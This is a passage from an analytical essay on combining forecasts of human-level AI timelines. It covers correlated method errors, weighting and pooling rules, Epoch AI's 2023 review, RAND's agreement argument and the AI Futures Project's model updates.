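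A base rate counted in calendar years depends very little on these beliefs. The beliefs might influence which projects a forecaster considers comparable, but the calculation itself uses only those projects' successes and the years spent on them. This makes the analogy more independent of the other methods, though not more accurate.

### Shared data, definitions and people

Forecasters also use the same measurements. Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data on compute and algorithms, and Alexander used the same data to correct Cotra's model. METR's time horizons appear both in simple extrapolations and in the AI Futures Project's causal model, and the project's November 2026 forecasts depend on a single METR report. If software tasks are a poor guide to other cognitive work, all of these forecasts will probably be too early.

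A shared input can also make errors cancel. Cotra and Davidson both relied on the AlexNet study, but correcting its low estimate of algorithmic progress moves her date earlier and his compute-based estimate later. An average of the two would have contained less of this error than Cotra's forecast did. To know whether errors will add up or cancel, a forecaster has to trace how the shared input affects each result.

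Different definitions of human-level AI can hide correlated errors. Suppose one forecaster copies another's timeline but adds ten years because her milestone is more demanding. Their errors are identical even though their dates differ. Definitions can also create false agreement. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets need criteria that someone can check, which usually means an easier milestone than the broad ones in expert surveys. If a market and a survey give the same year for milestones of different difficulty, their forecasts conflict.

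The people who make the forecasts also influence one another. For its 2023 comparison, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated, and turned the answers into weights. Neither question measures whether two forecasts are near-duplicates. A LessWrong reader complained that Karnofsky and Cotra influenced each other heavily through conversation, and that Samotsvety and the Metaculus community had already taken Cotra's model into account. The reader called this a "severe echo chamber effect" and so gave much more weight to analogies like Davidson's.

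When Epoch AI posted the same comparison on the EA Forum, another reader praised it but wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. Epoch AI had at least separated explicit models, with a combined median of 2089, from personal and group judgments, with a median of 2045. This separation helps because the judgments drew on the models, but it doesn't account for people in the second group who had read the same reports and talked to one another.

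An October 2022 survey of 91 users of the two forums suggests that this influence was concentrated. When asked whose timelines they deferred to, respondents named Cotra about as often as themselves, and at least twice as often as anyone else. They were volunteers, so they may not be typical even of those forums' users.

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models this kind of influence as a network in which experts exchange information before they report. The effect depends on who listens to whom. Suppose three forecasters start with independent errors of about 10 years. If each moves halfway towards the group's average, the average doesn't change, and its typical error is still 5.8 years. But the forecasts are now half as far apart, so a reader who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will be too confident. If two of the forecasters instead move halfway towards the third, the third's original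 forecast has two-thirds of the weight in the average, and the typical error rises to 7.1 years.

Some forecasters try to prevent this. In *broad timelines*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one says they usually report probabilities closer to their own view than to the view they hold after deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". They admit that the two are hard to separate, because their own view comes partly from talking to many people.

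### How much a third forecast adds

The cost of correlated errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that $n$ forecasts are equally good, each with an error of standard deviation $s$, and that every pair of errors has the correlation $r$. The variance of their sum contains $n$ terms of $s^2$, one for each forecast, and $n(n-1)$ terms of $rs^2$, for the pairs. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

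$$\frac{s^2\,(1 + (n-1)r)}{n}.$$

With three methods, an $s$ of 10 years and an $r$ of 0.6, the variance of the average is $100 \times 2.2/3$, or about 73, and its typical error is 8.6 years. If the errors were independent, the typical error would be 5.8 years. The average is about as accurate as one of 1.4 independent forecasts ($3/2.2$). The 0.6 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for human-level AI.

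Another way to see this is to split each forecast's variance of 100 into a shared part of 60 and a separate part of 40. Averaging three forecasts reduces the separate part to about 13 but leaves the shared part at 60. More forecasts of the same kind soon stop helping:

| Number of forecasts | Error if $r$ = 0 | Error if $r$ = 0.3 | Error if $r$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
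| 3 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are equivalent to fewer independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. When the correlation between forecast errors, $r$, is 0.6, even an unlimited number of forecasts is worth less than 1.7 independent ones.

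Ignoring the correlation also makes the combined forecast too narrow. Suppose the three methods' forecasts average 2045. If their errors were independent and normally distributed, a 95 percent interval would run from 2034 to 2056. With an $r$ of 0.6, it runs from 2028 to 2062. For someone whose plans depend on the chance of very early AI, that extra width may matter more than the choice of weights.

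### Weights that allow for correlation

If some methods are more closely related than others, equal weights are no longer the best choice. Let $\Sigma$ be the table of the variances and covariances of the errors, and let $w$ be the list of weights, which must add up to one. The combined forecast has the variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. At the minimum, every method's error must have the same covariance with the combined error, because otherwise moving a little weight from a method with a higher covariance to one with a lower covariance would improve the result. This condition gives the formula

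$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the approach to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. It assumes that none of the methods is systematically early or late.

For example, suppose that a gears-level model and a trend extrapolation have errors with a correlation of 0.8, because both depend on compute and benchmarks. An analogy has a correlation of 0.2 with each, and all three have the same typical error. By symmetry, the gears-level model and the trend get the same weight $a$, which leaves $1 - 2a$ for the analogy. As a multiple of $s^2$, the variance is

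$$3.6a^2 + (1-2a)^2 + 0.8a(1-2a) = 6a^2 - 3.2a + 1.$$

This is smallest when $a$ is $3.2/12$, or about 27 percent, so the analogy gets 47 percent. The analogy gets more than a third because it contributes information that the other two lack.

If the analogy's typical error is twice as large, with the same correlations, the variance becomes $16.4a^2 - 14.4a + 4$, and the best weights are 44 percent for each of the related methods and 12 percent for the analogy. Independence justifies a higher weight only if the method isn't much less accurate than the others. The reader who wanted to give analogies much more weight because they were more independent was assuming this without saying so.

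### Why the correlations are hard to use

The formula requires the true variances and correlations, which forecasters have to estimate. When the errors of two methods are highly correlated, a small mistake in the estimated correlation can change the weights greatly. The table shows the best weights for two methods with typical errors of 10 and 12 years.

| Correlation | Weight on the method with a 10-year error | Weight on the method with a 12-year error |
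|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 129% | −29% |

A negative weight makes sense when both methods probably miss in the same direction and the less accurate one misses by more, because the gap between them then indicates where the true date is. If the more accurate method gives 2040 and the other gives 2060, the weights in the last row produce a forecast of 2034, earlier than either. But this forecast depends on knowing that the correlation is 0.9 and not 0.8, which would give about 2042.

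Past forecasts can rarely establish how correlated two methods' errors are. If the measured correlation were 0.8 across ten independent cases, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 0.95. With 50 cases, it would still run from 0.67 to 0.88. There are no such cases for human-level AI, and a correlation measured on forecasts of next year's benchmarks might not apply to forecasts of a date decades away.

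The problem gets worse with more methods. According to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022), if experts' information can be correlated in any way, the number of past cases needed to learn the best way to combine their forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts. That number doesn't have to grow if the experts' information is independent once the outcome is known.

These difficulties help explain why forecasters in many fields have found that simple averages often beat carefully estimated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research showing that estimated weights can be further from the true best weights than equal weights are. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarizes an explanation by the economists Smith and Wallis that when the best weights are close to equal, errors in estimating them hurt the forecast more than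 the better weights could improve it.

In the example with three equally accurate methods, using the best weights instead of equal ones improves the forecast only slightly. If each method has a typical error of 10 years, the combined error is 7.75 years with equal weights and 7.57 with the best weights, a difference of about two months. A forecaster who overestimates the analogy's independence and gives it more than 60 percent of the weight does worse than she would with equal weights.

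Climate scientists face the same problem with far more data. *ClimateSet* (2023) lists ways climate models overlap. ACCESS-CM2, for example, uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 family, though they come from different institutes. Some models contribute up to 97 simulations and others only one, so an average over all simulations would mostly reflect the models with many. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) warns that treating models with common components as independent gives some groups of models unfair weight. Its solution is to use only a subset of models that share few components.

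Climate scientists can compare their models with decades of observations, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that they have not been able to identify a best model from the historical record, and that how to combine the models into a single projection remains unsolved. Forecasters of human-level AI have no comparable record, so they have even less reason to trust precise weights based on correlations.

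Forecasters can still avoid the worst double counting. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that when experts fall into separate clusters, the best combination averages within each cluster and then weights the clusters. In the three-method example, the analogy gets half the weight, and the gears-level model and the trend split the other half. The combined error is 7.58 years, almost exactly the minimum, and the forecaster only has to recognize which two methods are related. Forecasters still need a rough judgment of the methods' accuracy, because if the analogy's error is 20 years, the same rule gives a combined error of 11.9 years, compared with 9.5 for leaving the analogy out.

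The same approach works within a method. Cotra's model, Davidson's extension of it and Crox's update of Davidson could share one weight, because they are versions of the same calculation. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives this for the extreme case in which several experts are completely redundant, and they split the weight that one of them would have had alone.

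### RAND's argument from agreement

A key finding of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues was that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all moved towards earlier dates. They argued that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but added that all the methods had significant limitations. The shift is well documented. The median date for HLMI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, and Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

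The claim that the methods are independent is much weaker, and the report by Sarma and colleagues contains several reasons to doubt it. They write that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. They describe compute-based forecasting as a young field with few independent models. They also warn that the companies investing the most in AI often make the boldest claims about timelines, so the investment is not separate confirmation of the claims. They cite an "independent European policy assessment" as further support for early dates, but RAND published both that assessment and their report, and by their own account the assessment reviewed the same evidence.

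A simple calculation shows how much the claim depends on independence. Suppose each of the three methods has an 80 percent chance of giving an earlier forecast than before if human-level AI is closer than people thought, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. If the methods are independent, all three forecasts moving earlier is eight times as likely in the first case, which raises a 50 percent probability to 89 percent. Suppose instead there is a 60 percent chance that the forecasts move together because they reflect the same news, and that otherwise they move independently. This gives each pair a correlation of 0.6. All three moving earlier is then only about 2.6 times as likely in the first case, which raises the probability to 72 percent. A single forecast moving earlier would have raised it to 67 percent.

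Much of the shift probably came from the same news. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often moved quickly after major model releases. People were right to respond to this news, but a forecaster who has already changed her timeline because of the same releases and benchmark results should change it little more when she learns that others did so too.

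Sarma and colleagues also point out that dates moved earlier for several definitions of advanced AI. The survey date for full automation of labor, for example, moved from 2164 to 2116. These shifts add little independent support, because they come from the same surveys as the shift in HLMI, and the respondents had seen the same progress.

The list of converging methods also leaves out analogies, the method with the weakest links to the others. A forecast from analogies that uses a base rate per calendar year moves later with every year that passes without human-level AI, however impressive AI becomes, so it did not shift with the others. The methods that agree all respond to the same developments in AI.

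Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and having independent teams test the influential models. The correlation formulas support this recommendation more strongly than they support the argument from agreement. If three methods each have a typical error of 10 years, and their errors have pairwise correlations of 0.6, adding a fourth such method reduces the combined error only from 8.6 years to 8.4. Adding an equally accurate method with independent errors instead would reduce it to 6.5 years, if that method got its optimal weight of 42 percent.

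## Rules for combining the methods into one forecast

Choosing weights does not finish the job, because forecasters can apply the same weights with different formulas and get different results. The two most common are the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds. Suppose that $n$ methods give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that HLMI arrives by some year, and that their weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ add up to one. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

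$$P = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n.$$

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, raises the odds to the power of the method's weight, and multiplies the results:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{w_1} \left(\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right)^{w_2} \cdots \left(\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{w_n}.$$

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put an event at 10 percent and 1 percent, and a listener who doesn't know which to trust. With equal weights, the linear pool is 5.5 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2 percent. The gap widens as one probability approaches zero. If one method gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2030 and another gives it 0.01 percent, the linear pool is 25 percent and the geometric mean is 1 percent. Under the geometric rule, a single extreme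 probability can therefore almost determine the combined forecast, and a probability of exactly zero makes the forecast zero regardless of the other methods.

### When each rule makes sense

The linear pool suits forecasts that rest on competing assumptions, one of which is right. Each weight is then the probability that the corresponding assumption is true, and the pooled forecast follows from the rules of probability. Epoch AI gave this reason for using the linear pool on timeline models. The same reasoning applies when a forecaster weights a gears-level model by the probability that it includes everything important.

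An all-things-considered forecast is a person's final view after weighing several models and other evidence. If two well-informed people give probabilities of 10 and 50 percent, they have probably considered many of the same arguments, and it makes little sense to ask which of them has the true assumptions. Epoch AI combined such forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

One argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same answer whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both forecasters learn something that is four times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. The forecaster at 10 percent moves to 31 percent, and the one at 50 percent moves to 80 percent. The geometric mean is 57 percent in either order, but the linear pool is 55 percent if they update first and 63 percent if they pool first.

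The linear pool passes the same test if the evidence also changes the weights. Suppose the evidence had an 80 percent chance of appearing if HLMI arrives by 2050 and a 20 percent chance otherwise. The forecaster who said 50 percent should have given the evidence a 50 percent chance, and the one who said 10 percent should have given it 26 percent. Multiplying each forecaster's weight by that chance, then rescaling the weights to sum to 100 percent, raises the first forecaster's weight from 50 to 66 percent. The pool is then 63 percent whether the update comes before or after pooling. Rival models ought to gain or lose weight in this way when they predict the evidence well or badly, so the argument for the geometric mean applies mainly to people.

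Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the linear pool, a weighted average of probabilities, can be a fair compromise between people but does not make the best use of their evidence. Results from the forecasting site Metaculus mildly support this. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions, the geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the average of probabilities. Both methods gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the geometric mean's error was 0.130, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule. None of these questions took decades to resolve.

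### Weights that change with the year

Under a linear pool, the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the sources give it. Dietrich and List call this property eventwise independence. They cite a theorem that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools with fixed weights are the only rules that have this property and also preserve any forecast all the sources share. A timeline has many outcomes, so a forecaster who wants both properties has to use the same weights for every year.

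It is sensible to trust trends more for the next few years and less later, but applying those changing weights to cumulative probabilities can produce an impossible timeline. Suppose a trend gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2030 and 80 percent by 2050, while an analogy gives 2 and 17 percent. A forecaster who gives the trend 80 percent of the weight for 2030 and 20 percent for 2050 gets about 40 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2050, but HLMI can't be less likely to arrive by the later date. She can avoid this by applying the changing weights to the chance that HLMI arrives in each year if it has not arrived earlier. Those yearly chances are never negative, so the cumulative probability never falls.

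With the geometric rule, the result can also depend on how the years are divided. Two forecasters may both give a 70 percent chance by 2060, one putting 60 points before 2040 and 10 points between 2040 and 2060, and the other doing the reverse. Pooling their odds of arrival by 2060 gives 70 percent. Taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each of three periods (before 2040, 2040 to 2060, and later) and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent gives 62 percent. A linear pool gives 70 percent however the years are divided. Anyone who publishes a geometrically pooled timeline therefore needs to explain which version she used.

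### Epoch AI's 2023 review

Epoch AI used both rules in its 2023 review, the source of the comparisons in earlier sections. The review covered five explicit models and five forecasts based on judgment, and eight staff members gave weights to each group. The table lists the models with their average weights and the weights given by the two respondents who disagreed most. The last two rows give the pooled chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 under each set of weights.

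| Model | Chance by 2050 | Average weight | Respondent 3 | Respondent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 50% | 83% | 14% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 11% | 28% | 8% | 43% |
| Phase transitions in growth | 8% | 16% | 8% | 29% |
| Insight-based model | 8% | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| **Linear pool** | | 29% | 41% | 16% |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | | 24% | 39% | 13% |

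The insight-based model combines a guess at the share of discoveries needed for human-level AI that researchers have already made with the assumption that the rest will come at the same steady rate as major discoveries since 1945.

With the average weights, most of the 29 percent comes from Cotra's model, which contributes $0.50 \times 47$, or 23.5 points. Epoch AI published 27 percent because it fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the known points of each model and pooled the curves instead of the probabilities themselves. The fitting also affects other years. For example, the published chance by 2030 is 8 percent, although no model gave more than 8 percent and averaging the models' own figures gives 6 percent.

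The chance by 2050 depends more on the weights than on the pooling rule, although Epoch AI warned that the combined timeline was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the rule. With the average weights, changing the rule moves the result by 5 percentage points, while switching from Respondent 5's weights to Respondent 3's moves the linear pool by 25. The other six respondents' weights give between 25 and 38 percent. The warning may fit the distant future better, since the pooled models don't reach a 90 percent chance until 3022.

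The judgment-based forecasts were much closer together:

| Forecast | Median | Chance by 2050 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 60% | 40% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 2039 | 63% | 23% |
| Cotra's personal forecast, 2022 | 2040 | 60% | 17% |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 44% | 12% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 2059 | 40% | 8% |

Both rules give 57 percent for this group, because the choice of rule hardly matters when the forecasts are similar and none is extreme. Curve fitting caused a larger problem. Karnofsky gave a chance of more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the last two figures but not the first, and the curve gives a 24 percent chance by 2030. Someone who believed that would be unlikely to describe the chance by 2036 as "more than 10 percent". Epoch AI acknowledges in the review that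 the fitted curve probably misses important parts of what Karnofsky believed.

### What the two medians mean

The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. A reader of Epoch's summary on the EA Forum noted the 44-year gap and asked how much weight each group should get. Averaging the two dates gives 2067, but pooling the two timelines with equal weight gives a median in the early 2060s, because the median of a pool is generally not the average of the medians.

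Neither average is a good answer to the question. Epoch AI described the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgments as "posterior-forming", meaning that people start from something like the models and then add other evidence. The judgments already reflect the models, so averaging the two groups counts the models twice. The staff's weights also show this overlap. Respondent 3, who gave Cotra's model a weight of 83 percent, gave Cotra's personal forecast 47 percent, far more than anyone else did.

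The weights also leave out the chance that all five models are wrong, because the review rescaled the staff's judgments of the models' accuracy to add up to one. Suppose there was only a 60 percent chance that any of the models was accurate, and that a forecaster would otherwise rely on the judgments' 57 percent by 2050. Combining this with the models' average of 29 percent would give her $0.6 \times 29 + 0.4 \times 57$, or 40 percent. Rescaling implicitly assumes that the chance of AI would still equal the models' average if none of them were accurate.

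Another EA Forum reader doubted that a linear average made sense for whole brain emulation, because emulation is a separate route to AI rather than a rival account of the same route. AI arrives when either route succeeds. The other four models give a pooled probability of 29 percent by 2050. If emulation had an independent 25 percent chance, the total would be $1 - 0.71 \times 0.75$, or 47 percent. But Epoch AI's staff had little faith in the emulation model. If that model has a one in ten chance of being right, and emulation won't arrive by 2050 if it's wrong, the total is 31 percent. Epoch replied to the reader that many of the other models implicitly include emulation, in which case adding it separately would count it twice.

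These medians are now mainly of historical interest. Cotra's model had half of the weight, and correcting its rate of algorithmic progress makes its date more than a decade earlier. If that raised its probability of arrival by 2050 from 47 to 80 percent, for example, the linear pool would rise from 29 to 45 percent with the same weights.

### Drawing one method at random

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project also uses a linear pool, which its software computes by simulation. In each run, the program picks one of the three methods at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and draws a date from that method's timeline. After thousands of runs, the share of dates before 2050 is the pool's chance of HLMI by 2050.

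Drawing a date from every method and averaging them gives a very different result from picking one method per run. Suppose that a trend always gives 2035, a gears-level model 2055 and an analogy 2120, and that the three have equal weights. Picking one method per run gives a one in three chance of HLMI by 2040. Averaging the dates gives 2070 every time, a year that none of the methods gives, and no chance by 2040. A forecaster who is unsure which method is right should keep all three dates as separate possibilities in her timeline.

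Only the gears-level method gives the kind of system as well as a date. If the three methods have equal weights, two-thirds of the runs therefore produce a date but not the kind of system, which later parts of the model need. One possible fix is to use the kind of system from a gears-level run with a similar date.

The project's optional correction for a lack of disruption could halve a forecast. Suppose the pool gives a 20 percent chance of HLMI within five years, and a user thinks there would be a 60 percent chance of large disruption by now if HLMI were that close and a 10 percent chance otherwise. If she sees little disruption, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:9 ($0.25 \times 0.4/0.9$), which is a 10 percent chance.

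The correction should be smaller for someone who thinks HLMI could come from a sudden breakthrough. If half of the early arrivals would be sudden, with no more disruption beforehand than in a world where HLMI is far away, the chance of early HLMI falls only to 15 percent. The user should also check whether a method already accounts for the evidence. For instance, a trend based on AI revenue partly measures AI's effect on the economy, so correcting it for a lack of economic disruption could count the same observation twice.

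### How dependence enters

Correlation between methods doesn't change a linear pool. If two methods each give a 60 percent chance by 2040, their pool is 60 percent whether they use the same data or entirely different data. Each simulated date comes from only one method, so it doesn't matter whether the other would have produced a similar date.

A mistake that affects every method also shifts the pool. Suppose three methods give chances of human-level AI by 2040 of 60, 50 and 10 percent if compute keeps growing quickly, and 40, 35 and 8 percent if growth slows. With equal weights, the pool is 40 percent in the first case and about 28 percent in the second. A forecaster who has overlooked the possible slowdown will report 40 percent, and averaging won't reveal her mistake.

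Correlation does more harm when a forecaster treats agreement as extra evidence. Dietrich and List discuss multiplicative pooling, which suits people who each have private information. Suppose three people start at 20 percent, and each then learns something that raises her estimate to 40 percent. If they learned three independent things, the combined probability is 83 percent, because each multiplies the odds by 2.7. If they all read the same report, the combined probability is still 40 percent. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds give 40 percent in both cases, which is right for the shared report but much too low for independent evidence.

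*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that this caution is a general weakness of averaging. A weighted average of several forecasters' probabilities is under-confident, because it doesn't make full use of what they know separately. Some forecasters therefore sharpen the result by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Squaring the odds in Epoch AI's judgment-based timeline would have these effects:

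| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published pool | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| With the odds squared | 10% | 64% | 98% |

Squaring makes the timeline much narrower at both ends. This would be reasonable only if the forecasters had largely separate evidence, but most of them had read the same models and followed the same advances in AI. Someone preparing for early AI would see a 10 percent chance by 2030, although the forecasters had given figures between 12 and 29 percent.

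### Grouping methods and sharing inputs

A forecaster can keep near-duplicates from dominating a linear pool by grouping related methods before setting the weights. If all five of Epoch AI's models had equal weights, the chance by 2050 would be 20 percent, since three of the five are outside-view models that give 8 to 11 percent. Giving half of the weight to those three and half to the other two raises it to 22.5 percent. The difference is modest, but it would grow if somebody published two more base-rate models that each gave 9 percent. The equally weighted pool would drop to 17 percent, while the grouped pool would barely change. Without groups, the forecast depends on which kind of model researchers publish most often.

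When several methods use the same uncertain input, such as compute growth, the simulation can draw its value once per run and use it in all of them. This does not change the linear pool, because each run takes its date from only one method. It does matter inside a gears-level model that takes the earliest date from several routes. Suppose two routes would both succeed by 2040 if compute grows quickly, which has a 50 percent chance, and neither would otherwise. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 50 percent, which is the result of drawing compute growth once per run. Drawing it separately for each route would wrongly give 75 percent.

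Sharing the input also lets the forecaster sort the runs by its value afterwards. In the earlier example with three methods, she could report 40 percent if compute keeps growing quickly, 28 percent if it slows, and 34 percent overall if the two cases are equally likely. A reader who knows more about chip supply or company finances can apply their own probabilities to the two cases.

### Reporting by scenario

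Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to look at the views of technological change behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as if they were independent. They sort experts into three groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect present methods, with more compute and small improvements, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning needs either targeted improvements, which puts AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, or a more radical change, which could delay it to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for AGI but expect it to transform the economy slowly.

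Scenarios of this kind can form a linear pool. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | 30% | 95% |
| Deep learning needs targeted improvements | 40% | 45% |
| AI needs a radically new approach | 30% | 5% |

Two of the three scenarios behind the pooled forecast of 48 percent give probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so the pool does not mean moderate confidence in a date around 2040. The table also shows how evidence would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from training runs costing \$10 billion or more can handle new kinds of problems. If those models did badly and the weights changed to 10, 50 and 40 percent, the pool would fall to 34 percent.

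Forecasters who use scenarios still need weights, because a decision about long-term research depends on how likely each scenario is. They can avoid false precision by reporting a range. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine opinions, includes methods that use imprecise probabilities, which are sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. For Epoch AI's models, the eight staff members' weights would give a range of 16 to 41 percent by 2050. That range covers disagreement about the weights, but not errors the models share.

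### Forecasts of different milestones

All of these rules assume that the forecasts are about the same event. Epoch AI's review mixed forecasts of transformative AI, AGI, a demanding Turing test, brain emulation and a new mode of economic growth, and warned that these were slightly different things. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that even the standard definitions differ. One, for example, covers only long-term planning and the abilities an AI would need to take over. Averaging the probabilities of different events gives a number that isn't the probability of any of them.

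Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: the first system with a capability, the capability's use in widely available products, and measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

A forecaster who can estimate the delay between two milestones can convert a forecast of one into a forecast of the other before pooling. Suppose she gives the first human-level system a 20 percent chance of existing by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 70 percent by 2050, and expects social transformation to follow either 10 or 20 years later, with equal probability. Her chance of transformation by 2050 is then the average of the chances that the system exists by 2040 and by 2030, or 35 percent. If another forecaster also puts transformation by 2050 at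 35 percent, the two agree. Averaging the first forecaster's unconverted 70 percent with the second's 35 percent would give about 53 percent and make them appear to disagree.

The delay is very uncertain. According to Sarma and colleagues, electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a factory, but very capable AI might help companies adopt it. Using one estimate of the delay to convert several forecasts would give them all the same error.

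Conversion also assumes that forecasters give harder milestones later dates, but survey results don't always fit this. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is easier to meet in most respects than the definition of HLMI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, yet the institute's experts gave the later date. Adjusting the two dates for difficulty would move them further apart.

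## How the AI Futures Project combined methods in 2025 and 2026

Few forecasters explain how they weighted different methods. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, is a partial exception. It published four forecasts between December 2025 and November 2026 and gave reasons for most of the changes. The forecasts concern these milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
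| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the top human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

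TED-AI is the closest to human-level AI, but it is harder to reach than an Automated Coder or a SAR because it has to match top experts, not just be good at developing AI.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model combines trend extrapolation with a gears-level model. The forecaster extends the trend in METR's time horizons, guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and converts that into a requirement for effective compute. The forecaster then uses a causal model of AI research to estimate when the leading company will meet the requirement. As in Davidson's model, AI speeds up the research that improves it, in this case by writing the code for experiments. This feedback is limited because each gain in efficiency takes more research than the last, and because experiments need compute as well as code.

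Once AI does all the coding, the pace of research depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model tracks how quickly AI's taste improves. In its median case, better taste alone can't produce runaway progress, because each doubling of the research speedup would take 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

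The AI Futures Project did not rely on expert opinion because experts disagree with one another, most don't seem to have thought hard about forecasting AGI, and their answers change greatly with the wording of the question. It thought estimates based on the brain had done surprisingly well, but that by 2025 benchmarks offered better evidence about how much compute AGI needs. It also did not rely on extrapolating revenue, because growth might level off, as it had in every earlier fast-growing technology sector, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

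That last objection applies to time horizons too. Kokotajlo wondered whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month at 80 percent success or one of 100 years. He thought METR's trend was the best single source of evidence but was nervous about relying on it so heavily. He wrote that such a detailed model suits only someone who has already asked simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts expect it. The model gives no explicit weight to base rates like Davidson's.

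The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. In a comparison where the gap was five years, about one year came from revised parameters, two from a smaller effect of AI on research, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from including compute for experiments. Most of the change came from rethinking the model, and only a little from new evidence about AI. The old model had assumed, without its authors noticing, that gains in software efficiency never get harder to find.

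### Adjusting the model by judgment

With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032 in his all-things-considered forecast, mainly because the model probably contained mistakes and limitations he didn't know about, and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model, choosing 2030 instead of the model's December 2028, and by December 2025 he thought his own date looked better.

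Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He kept its median and widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6 percent chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Two people using nearly the same model could therefore give it quite different weights without stating them.

Lifland's adjustment is reasonable if unknown mistakes usually make forecasts too early. Mistakes in his previous model did so, but those in Cotra's biological anchors model made its forecast too late, and past technology forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. A forecaster who knows only that a model has flaws has a better reason to widen its distribution, as Kokotajlo did, than to move its median.

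### April 2026

Three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to METR's revised time horizons, its tests of new models, and the continuation of the recent fast trend. Both forecasters had put the doubling time at 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo lowered to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

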